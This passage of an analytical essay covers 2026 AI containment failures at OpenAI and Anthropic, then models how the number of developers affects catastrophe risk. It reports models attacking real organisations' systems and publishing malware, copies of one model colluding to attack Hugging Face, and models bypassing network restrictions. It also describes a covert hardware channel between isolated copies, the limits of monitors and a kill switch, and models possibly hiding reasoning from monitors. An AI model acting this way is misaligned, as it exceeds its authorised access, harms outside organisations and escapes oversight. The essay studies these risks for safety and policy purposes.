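### Anthropic's models and the open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained access to an outside organisation's real systems. Three organisations were affected, the first in April. That is about one run in 23,500, but large developers run so many tests that even a rate this low can produce several incidents.

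These models reached the internet without breaking out of containment. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environments, machines that should have been offline were connected. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so they treated the real companies they found as part of the exercise. They used basic methods to get into the companies' systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the time it published its report had not noticed the intrusions.

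The three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a piece of malicious software would be wrong on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation and published the software, which ran on 15 real systems.
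- An unreleased research model, the newest of the three, concluded that its target was real and stopped, though only after it had broken in.

Anthropic finds this order mildly encouraging but accepts that three unplanned incidents can't establish a trend. The incidents do expose a weakness in the simulated worlds that Chalmers recommended. If containment fails, an AI that still believes it is in a simulation may do things it would refuse to do if it knew they were real.

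Anthropic considers its case closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and its models did less to get out than OpenAI's. That difference matters less to anyone relying on containment, because both companies wrongly believed their tests were sealed.

Other developers have had similar trouble. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* mentions an incident at Meta, also in tests by Irregular, and Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* also names Google. In August, OpenAI reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of a test, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another laboratory's models. The institute had deliberately given these models internet access and told them which systems to leave alone,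 so the instructions failed more than the technical barriers did.

### A second escape, and the cost of stronger boxes

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and putting its largest planned training run on hold. It also required stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" to the company's research and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers. This is medium containment on the scale that Babcock and colleagues use.

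Containment failed again within weeks. On September 20, a model in training was given the harmless task of finding information about someone who had written a blog post. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI had a safety case for this work, an argument backed by evidence that the work was safe. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company admitting that the safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. It had also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

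The second assumption held up. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a human reviewer was looking at the alert three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and the staff were confused about whether it was meant to. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

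OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, using a stored copy of part of the web. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several barriers around the models, including virtual machines and a network boundary that cuts off the whole cluster. It concludes from the July incident that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone.

The company also used its strongest models to attack its own defences. The models found flaws in almost all of the few outside connections it had kept for purposes such as logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. According to an OpenAI statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), they found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from the monitors, but they did find a way for isolated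 copies to signal to each other through side effects of the hardware. This is the kind of covert channel that Yampolskiy warned about, and the developers learned of it only because an AI was looking for it on their behalf.

OpenAI patched these flaws, but the AI is still not completely isolated. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the company considers full isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections.

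In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for halting jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every research job needs its approval before a model can produce output. Once someone revokes the approval, output stops within 35 seconds, and if Control Room breaks down, it blocks every job. This addresses the September failure, because a job no longer has to shut itself down correctly. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitoring program has decided to stop the job. In July, OpenAI took days to notice that anything was wrong, and a faster switch would not have shortened that delay.

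Catching the next escape therefore depends mostly on the monitors. The copies in July wrote openly about their plans in their reasoning, but a later model might learn not to. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI knows about this risk and tries to train its models in ways that make it less likely.

### Bad engineering or an unequal contest

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told Fortune that he has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026). According to Perfil's account of the interview, *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*, he said that OpenAI's agents had done exactly what people asked of them and that the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed. LeCun is also a competitor of OpenAI, since he now runs AMI Labs, a company trying to replace today's language models with a different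 kind of AI.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, also blames the company. In the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she argues that very basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident, and that talk of rogue AI helps OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its product look powerful.

By contrast, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks, expects in *AISN #78* that computer security will need years of work before it can contain AI reliably. Because AI is improving much faster than computer security, the Center predicts many more escapes unless developers deliberately slow down.

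The engineering explanation has a lot of merit. OpenAI had a warning in May and was not running its monitors on the tests, and Anthropic's machines were connected to the internet. But OpenAI had tested its July sandbox, and the models got out by combining previously unknown flaws. LeCun's claim that the agents did what people asked is only partly right. OpenAI had asked them to attack software in a test, but some noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was probably out of bounds and went ahead anyway. A few refused to take part for that reason.

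The two sides are mostly answering different questions. LeCun and Khlaaf are explaining why these containment systems failed, while the Center for AI Safety is predicting whether better ones will keep up with better models. The autumn tests are more relevant to that prediction than the July break-in. By then OpenAI had strong reason to be careful and had spent heavily on its defences, yet its own models still found flaws in nearly every remaining connection. That counts against the idea that ordinary good practice is enough. But OpenAI found these flaws before they did any damage, and it could use the same models to help fix them. If each round of testing finds fewer new flaws than the last, even as the models improve, that would support LeCun's confidence in engineering, while a steady or rising number would support the Center for AI Safety.

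Even if every failure so far was an engineering failure, that wouldn't justify LeCun's lack of concern. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, also held OpenAI's management responsible for the July attack, but Perfil notes that he reached the opposite conclusion, that companies must answer for what happens. If competent companies keep making mistakes of this kind, the fact that each one was avoidable is not very reassuring.

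### Weak boxes under competition

None of these sandboxes came close to the strict containment described in the theoretical literature. The one in July, for example, could reach a service that was connected to the internet. The models were also well short of superintelligence, and they were pursuing test scores rather than freedom. The incidents are therefore poor evidence about whether a sealed building that lets out only a few yes-or-no answers could hold an AI much cleverer than its keepers, but much better evidence about how companies contain their models while competing with each other.

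Competitive pressure gives a company little incentive to adopt safety controls that its rivals don't. In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, calls this the fundamental dilemma. A real air gap, which cuts data centres off from the internet, would be a particularly expensive control. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that it would in effect mean moving the research teams into the data centres. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that he doubted the safety benefit would justify this burden for a company acting alone. It also cites an OpenAI security engineer who explained that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments, which draw on many tools and resources. CNA reports that about 400 scientists have since called for frontier models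 to start out behind air gaps.

However, some developers have taken burdensome precautions despite competition. OpenAI paused training twice and held back its largest run while its rivals kept working. According to InfoCom, Anthropic had started restricting its newer models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its own rule. The companies gave up weeks of work and a good deal of computing power, but they acted after public embarrassment, and neither has gone as far as moving its researchers to Iowa. This roughly fits what Babcock and colleagues expected of developers in a race.

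A single well-funded project with no rivals could take much stricter precautions, such as leaving its monitors on during every test and waiting months between one model and the next, but it might not. The warning in May failed to reach the right people inside OpenAI, which could happen in any large organisation, including a monopoly. Outsiders also helped find these failures. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI's own alert went off, and Anthropic discovered its April intrusion because a competitor had published an embarrassing report. The incidents are therefore better evidence that competing companies contain their models badly than that a single project would do it well.

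### One model as a crowd

A single project would still have to manage how copies of its AI behave towards each other. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the independent evaluator METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated copies had communicated and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

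According to OpenAI, some of these copies looked for security flaws, others searched for passwords or coordinated the rest, and some dropped their own tasks to gather things that might be useful to the group. One copy hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it thought this was unauthorised. Another copy then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated that as permission. Some copies left when they saw what was going on, and a few took destructive action to stop the others from transferring private data.

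OpenAI thinks this began in training, where it let copies work together on shared tasks, and that the habit carried over to settings where they should have been working alone. If so, it is a side effect of teamwork, which developers very much want because teams of copies can do more than a single copy.

Containing even a single system therefore requires separating its copies from each other as well as from the outside world. Bostrom's idea of showing people an answer only when several oracles agree on it offers little protection if the oracles can discuss the answer first. Testing copies one at a time is also misleading, because the copies in July achieved far more by pooling their discoveries than any of them could have alone.

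## Does adding developers raise the chance of a catastrophe?

The simplest reason to want fewer developers is that each one runs tests that can go wrong, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did in 2026.

### Repeated draws

Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing which ones are dangerous. Some people who want fewer AI projects apply this to AI, counting each powerful new system a developer builds as a draw. Most systems may be harmless, but a few are misaligned and look like the others until it is too late. If one misaligned system is enough for a catastrophe, it makes sense to build powerful systems as rarely as possible and to spend the time in between on alignment research, which lowers the chance that each new system is misaligned.

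The argument assumes that a misaligned system can do more harm than an aligned one can prevent. Its supporters point out that people die easily, that threats against a few well-placed people might be enough to gain control, and that engineered pathogens look easier to release than to stop. If they are right, building an aligned system three months before a competitor builds a misaligned one doesn't achieve much, but if defence is about as easy as attack, that lead could be very valuable.

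Each dangerous system trained is another draw, or chance of catastrophe, so a single project that trains five generations of a model draws five times. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that the catastrophic risks recur at different stages of development, including long after the first AGI (artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking). A monopoly can wait between systems, but nothing forces it to, so it reduces the number of draws only if it also trains fewer dangerous systems.

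Adding developers could also reduce the risk. Each extra project is another attempt at solving alignment, and if one found a solution and shared it, every developer would be more likely to build a safe AI. If one laboratory showed convincingly that standard training produces AIs that seek power, its competitors and governments would probably take more care, whereas a monopoly with complacent leaders might never look for such evidence. However, a method for aligning AI may be a valuable trade secret, which its discoverer would have a reason not to share. A frightening demonstration also achieves little unless somebody can make the other developers act on it.

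The balance between these arguments probably changes as AI gets more capable. While people can still switch off a misbehaving system and study what went wrong, every developer can learn from extra projects, as Anthropic learned from OpenAI's July incident. That benefit disappears once a single failure is irreversible, because no one can then apply the lesson.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that any new system has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned, and that a misaligned system escapes if its containment fails. A single careful project's containment fails 20 per cent of the time, so its risk of an escape is 0.10 × 0.20, or 2 per cent. At five hurried laboratories, containment fails half the time, so each has a risk of 5 per cent. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one misaligned system escapes is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>,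 or about 23 per cent.

That comparison changes both the number of projects and how careful they are. The other rows of the table change fewer things at once.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one escape that nobody stops |
|---|---|
| One careful project | 2% |
| One hurried project | 5% |
| Five careful projects, independent failures | 9.6% |
| Five hurried projects, independent failures | 23% |
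| Five hurried projects, all misaligned or none, boxes fail independently | 9.7% |
| Five hurried projects, everything fails together | 5% |
| Five hurried projects, independent failures, rivals stop nine escapes in ten | 2.5% |

In this example, five careful projects carry almost five times the risk of one, while haste multiplies a single project's risk by two and a half. The number of projects therefore matters more than haste here, but only if the projects' failures are independent.

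Developers' failures aren't fully independent in practice. The leading developers use similar training methods and data, and people move between them. Some also share suppliers. Anthropic and Meta, for example, both had trouble in test environments from the same outside firm. If failures were perfectly correlated, five hurried laboratories would be no more dangerous than one, because they would all fail in the same cases. But this requires containment failures to be correlated as well as misalignment. If the five AIs are always misaligned together but their containment fails independently, containment will almost certainly fail in at least one laboratory, and the risk is still nearly 10 per cent.

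In the last row, the other four laboratories' systems catch most escapes. To do as well as the single careful project, they would have to stop about 92 per cent of escapes. This row can't be combined with the ones on correlation, because if all five systems are misaligned at once, none can be trusted to catch an escape. A shared solution to alignment could also bring the risk down to about 2.5 per cent, if it cut the chance of misalignment from 10 per cent to 1 per cent at all five laboratories.

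### *Racing to the Precipice*

The five laboratories in the example hurry because the example says so. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model to work out how much a race would make developers hurry. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
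- *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When it is high, a team gains little by skimping on precautions.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI. At 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is *c* − *s* because precautions slow the team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

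The simplest case is one where no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning goes up by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But it also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so

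*s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

When *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, teams in a two-team race choose complete safety. In a five-team race, each team chooses *s* = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Each team does what is best for itself given the others' choices, but the outcome is terrible for all of them.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', a team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take more risks than strong ones because they have little chance of winning otherwise.

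If every team has full information, only the gap between the top two teams, *Δ*, matters. The second team can win only by setting its safety more than *Δ* below the leader's. This is worth doing whenever the leader's safety is above *Δ*/*e*, so the leader lowers its own safety to *Δ*/*e* to stay in front. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

For *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

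| What the teams know | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 67% |

In every row, risk rises with the number of teams. It also rises or stays the same as the teams learn more, which surprised Armstrong and his colleagues. A team that knows nothing has to choose a level of safety that suits an average situation, while a team with more information can tell when cutting corners would be to its advantage.

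Adding teams can raise or lower the risk. If teams know only their own capability and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent when *µ* is 1, but lowers it from 3 to 1.3 per cent when *µ* is 5. The risk falls in the second case because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are racing. Armstrong and colleagues still thought that merging teams would usually help, and that dividing them would be useful only in very specific situations.

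The model leaves out repeated draws, because only the winner can cause a disaster. Extra teams in it add danger only by making the winner careless, so anyone who accepts both arguments should add the two dangers together. The model also understates the risk from a monopoly. Its single team has nobody to beat, so it chooses complete safety, which removes all risk. The history of containment shows that no real project has that option.

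### When more information helps

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their two-state model, luck also affects who wins. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely, and they find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. Except in very decisive races, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, because two rivals may discover that they are far apart, and then neither has much reason to take risks. The model also lets the loser's carelessness contribute to a disaster, and the race becomes more dangerous as that contribution grows.

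Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more optimistic about rivals that can watch each other. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome, so the leader stops once it is far enough ahead of safety research and waits for the research or the other firm to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can persist. Self-interest is enough to sustain this restraint, because a firm that speeds up endangers its own future income.

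Pacing becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built, because a firm with a secret AI system can gain a large lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that information is dangerous, but in its model each team chooses once and can't respond to what the others do, so information only helps it decide whether to cheat. Real companies choose repeatedly, which makes the newer model the better guide on this point. Its result is less encouraging for the present, when firms have not released their strongest AI systems. The newer model also has only two firms, so it doesn't show whether five would manage the same restraint.

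### How much the number of laboratories matters

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a fixed pool of resources divided among more and more firms. As the number of firms grows, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety, so the industry moves faster and takes more risk. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This would explain how company leaders can sincerely warn about a technology while spending billions on building it.

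Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, attaches numbers to a similar story. His model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Laboratories decide how much of their computing power to spend on capability research. Slower research leaves more time for safety research, so in most of Gan's cases an extra month of delay makes a catastrophe less likely. A laboratory in a race accepts the delay only if the month removes at least this much hazard:

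*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, *κ* is how much arriving earlier improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's total value. With three laboratories, this threshold is about 8.3 per cent a month on Gan's numbers. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points. Another 0.5 comes from each laboratory counting only a third of the danger it creates, and the remaining 7.5 comes from competition for the prize. If one rule bound all three laboratories, the threshold would be 0.25 per cent a month, because slowing down together doesn't change who wins.

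The resulting chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two laboratories, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. Under a common rule it is 6 per cent, and the period lasts 69 months, compared with 18 for three racing laboratories. The formula gives the same threshold for *N* = 1 as for the common rule, so on these assumptions a lone laboratory's chance would also be about 6 per cent. The first rival therefore adds most of the danger, and cutting five laboratories to two would leave more than half of it.

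Gan took the 75 per cent and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of the contest until three laboratories behaved that way, so these percentages are not forecasts. Comparisons between them are more useful than the percentages themselves, though they depend on the same inputs. For example, halving *κ*, which makes arriving first matter less, lowers the risk from 75 to 49 per cent, a slightly larger reduction than removing one of the three laboratories would achieve.

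In the main version of his model, Gan also holds the industry's total hazard constant as laboratories join, provided they all work at the same pace. This separates the effect of racing from the effect of having more laboratories that could each cause a catastrophe. If each new laboratory instead adds its own hazard, each one may race less hard once there are more than three, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculated.

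### Experiments on racing

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested the incentives on 338 participants in a two-player race. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the risk that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, so players didn't know when it would end.

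Contrary to the experimenters' prediction, players took risks about equally often whether the maximum chance of a setback was 60 or 90 per cent. Their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices. They were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and players who had fallen behind chose it more often than those in the lead. These patterns fit the theory that rivals make each other careless, but they come from exploratory analysis and need to be confirmed by a second experiment. Each setback also affected only one player, and a danger that threatened both might have made them more cautious.

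That experiment always had two players, so it can't show what happens when more join. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran a similar game with language models in groups of up to five. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily as groups grew from three players to five, and the patterns differed between models. This is weak evidence against the theory, because models that could recite the rules often lost track of the score or miscalculated the payoffs, and some changed their behaviour when the same game was presented differently. Nobody has directly tested whether adding competitors makes people take more risks with AI, so the claim still depends mainly on theoretical models like Gan's.

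### Whether competition can reward safety

Forethought argues that competition can also push developers to improve safety. Rivals have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Customers may prefer the safer product if they can identify it. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to look for faults in its own tests.

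The condition about customers matters because a business can tell whether a model writes bad code, but not whether it would behave differently once nobody could stop it. A deceptive system would do well in everyday use. Competition should therefore improve the kinds of safety that buyers notice, but they would have to rely on experts or a regulator to detect hidden misalignment.

A laboratory might also slow its rivals by slowing its own work. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm credibly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds much less benefit. In his main case, a small reduction by one laboratory doesn't change what the other two do, and a large one makes them slow down only part of the way. With other values for the prize, the other two would speed up. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 don't settle the question, because they were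 short and each applied to only part of the company's work.

Government regulation is the more dependable way to slow a race without merging the projects, but its effect depends heavily on what it regulates. In Gan's model, requiring every laboratory to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 per cent, because the laboratories race harder with what they have left. A binding limit on the pace of research would do far more. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but includes no such limit, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

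Forethought mentions a rule under which a central body would have to approve any training run that produces a significantly more capable AI. Critics reply that this would itself be a form of centralisation. It would centralise one important decision, but companies would still own separate systems, and a regulator that can forbid a training run can't necessarily use the AI for its own ends. Such a rule could also address the problem of repeated draws by limiting how many dangerous systems developers train. Rules that only made laboratories more careful would not solve that problem, because in the invented example five careful projects are still almost five times as dangerous as one.

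A single project might not end the race. Forethought points out that teams within it could still compete, perhaps for computing time or the right to build the next model. But they would have a common employer who could tell them all to stop.

### Theft

More projects also give thieves more targets. Someone who steals a model's weights gets a working copy without the developer's safeguards. For many purposes, a thief needs to steal from only one of several similar laboratories, so the weakest security in the industry matters more than the average.

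Suppose a foreign intelligence agency has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the model from a single project. If there are three projects and the agency has to divide its efforts, its chance against each might fall to one in three. It would still have a 70 per cent chance of stealing at least one model, if the attempts are independent. The chance against each project would have to fall to about 21 per cent for three projects to be as secure as one. This calculation exaggerates the danger if the easiest laboratory to rob is also well behind the others, because the agency would get a weaker model.

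Forethought accepts that one project would probably be harder to steal from, since it would have more money for security and better access to government protection. But it would also be a much more attractive target, so hostile states might attack it earlier and with greater effort, leaving it less time to prepare. A merger would reduce the number of separate security systems, each with its own weaknesses, but every employee and building adds weaknesses too, so a single project that grew larger than all the old ones together could be easier to get into. Governments could also provide security to several companies or require it from them. Forethought doesn't reach a firm view on the overall effect. It thinks a merger is more likely to stop less capable thieves from stealing models than to stop China, which has the skills and would have an even stronger reason to try.

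Current security is weak enough that this distinction matters in practice. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the security firm Irregular, summarises a study co-written by the firm's chief executive. The study identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a model's files and defines five levels of protection. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly level 3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff but not the most capable states. At that level, a determined state might succeed whether there is one project or five. The number of projects matters more for attackers who are barely capable of succeeding.

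Thieves can also steal algorithmic insights, the methods that make training work. RAND, the American research institute behind the study of model files, extended that study to these insights and found 44 ways to steal them. It considers them harder to protect than weights because they are spread across an organisation. Hundreds of people may know a useful training method, whereas a model file can be kept on a few guarded machines. A merger would reduce the number of people who know the method only if the new project also employed fewer researchers or told each of them less.

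Some copying doesn't require a break-in. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Although those models come from four different developers, the accusations don't show that more projects mean more theft, because distillation relies on public access. A single company that sold its model to everyone would be open to an attack that four companies with sealed models would avoid.

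### Whether a merger would slow progress

Merging projects would also change how fast AI improves, but people disagree about whether it would speed progress up or slow it down. Forethought expects a merged project to have more bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas, both of which would slow it down. Some people think this slowdown would be the main consequence of a merger. They cite nuclear fusion, where many groups tried different designs in the 1960s, but progress slowed after most of the money went to one design, the tokamak. Sceptics answer that fusion needed better magnets and materials, so the field may have centralised because the problem was hard. The Manhattan Project, a popular example of centralisation speeding up progress, is a poor guide to mergers because there was hardly any American work on a bomb for it to absorb.

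On the other hand, a merged project could pool its members' computing power and stop them from duplicating each other's experiments. Gan assumes that research goes twice as fast with four times the computing power. On that assumption, merging four equal laboratories would double the pace of any one of them alone, before accounting for any slowdown from bureaucracy.

A slowdown would make a catastrophe less likely if safety research continued in the meantime. In Gan's calibration, a year of that research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would otherwise have been. A merger that brought the most dangerous systems forward by a year would lose that benefit. The merged project could choose to go slower than its pooled computing power allowed, but its choice would depend partly on whether it still had rivals. A merger of Western companies would still leave it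 competing with the Chinese developers.

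## Can rival AI systems keep one another in check?

In the invented example with five hurried laboratories, the risk of an escape that nobody stops fell from 23 to 2.5 per cent once rivals caught nine escapes in ten. Many people who prefer several AI powers to one hope for a similar effect, with systems of similar strength making it hard for a misaligned one to take over. This can work only if defence keeps up with attack, the systems fail in different ways, and they don't collude against the people overseeing them.

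### One aligned system in ten

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make the basic case for having many systems in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. They suppose that each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that the winner is aligned. If many systems survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can act as humanity's advocates.

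With only ten systems, the number of aligned ones depends on luck. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that all ten are misaligned is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35 per cent, which leaves a 65 per cent chance that at least one is aligned. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 10 per cent chance that a single winner is aligned, because an aligned winner has no rivals, while a lone aligned system among ten faces nine misaligned ones. The benefit of having many systems depends on how many aligned ones it takes to protect people.

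| Aligned systems needed, out of ten | If each has a 10% chance of being aligned | If each has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 65% | almost 100% |
| At least two | 26% | almost 100% |
| At least three | 7% | almost 100% |
| At least six | 0.01% | 99.8% |
| At least eight | almost 0% | 93% |
| All ten | almost 0% | 35% |
| *A single winner, for comparison* | 10% | 90% |

If most systems are misaligned, ten are safer than one only if one or two aligned systems can protect everybody. If most are aligned, ten are safer as long as the aligned ones can cope with two misaligned rivals. The row in which all ten must be aligned represents the argument from repeated draws, which assumes that a single misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe.

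Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity could survive with a "critical mass" of aligned systems, though they don't say how many that would take. Even without one, they think people might keep some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics. They also accept that people could die as bystanders in a long war between AIs. They tentatively conclude that several superintelligences would be safer than one, provided lasting conflict is rare.

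### Naam's case for plural AI

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, also prefers many competing AIs, but his argument doesn't rely on some share of them being aligned. *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam, 2026) contrasts a world run by one supposedly perfect AI with a "plural" world in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI. Naam expects accidents and malicious use in the plural world, as happened with printing and the internet, but thinks those technologies improved life overall. He argues that anyone who wants a single AI bears the burden of proof, because the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments, while more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power.

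In an interview in *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) explains how wide access to AI could make people safer. Defenders everywhere would have the tools to secure their own systems, and developers could use each other's AIs to check their own. He thinks competition between several closed developers is already much less risky than a monopoly, and that open weights add a further benefit. Someone could accept the first of these two claims and still reject the second.

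Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. That condition leaves out some cases that worry his opponents, such as a model that helps a small group build a weapon. Convincing evidence might also come only after thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, when nobody can recall them. A government can lift a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary, but Naam could reply that governments rarely give up such powers, so that mistake may be hard to reverse too.

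### Attack and defence

The offence-defence balance describes whether attack or protection is easier when both sides have similar AI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein build a simple model of it, in which the first AI to become powerful tries to disable the second before the second can protect itself. Three lengths of time matter:

- *A* is how long the first AI needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- *D* is how long the second AI needs to set up a defence.
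- *L* is how far the second AI lags behind the first.

The attack succeeds if it takes less time (*A*) than the second AI's lag (*L*) plus the time the second AI needs to build a defence (*D*), or *A* < *D* + *L*. If an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 3 and the second AI is 15 days behind, the defence is ready on day 18 and both survive. If the attack takes 6 days and the second AI is 60 days behind, the second AI loses before it has started on a defence. The model favours a single winner because the defence must take less time than the attack by at least the length of the lag.

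Open-weight models are about three months behind the leading closed ones, so an AI that needed less time than that to attack would beat them, however quick their defence. The leading closed developers are much closer to one another, so this model supports having several of them more than it supports open weights.

More rivals also make attacking less attractive than defending. An AI that wants to be the only one left has to defeat all the others, and if it isn't sure that it is ahead, it risks being hit first. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that more developers would also make it harder for humanity to decide against building such systems, so they don't conclude that adding developers makes people safer overall.

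In computer security, the balance between attack and defence depends on how thoroughly both sides search for flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the attacker and defender are equally likely to find any one of them, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker gets in if it finds a single flaw that the defender missed. If each side finds 90 per cent of the flaws, the attacker almost certainly gets in. At 99 per cent its chance is still 63 per cent, but at 99.9 per cent it falls to about 10 per cent. Equal improvements on both sides therefore help the defender once the search is nearly complete. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite earlier work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe describing this pattern, in which small investments favour attack and large ones may favour defence.

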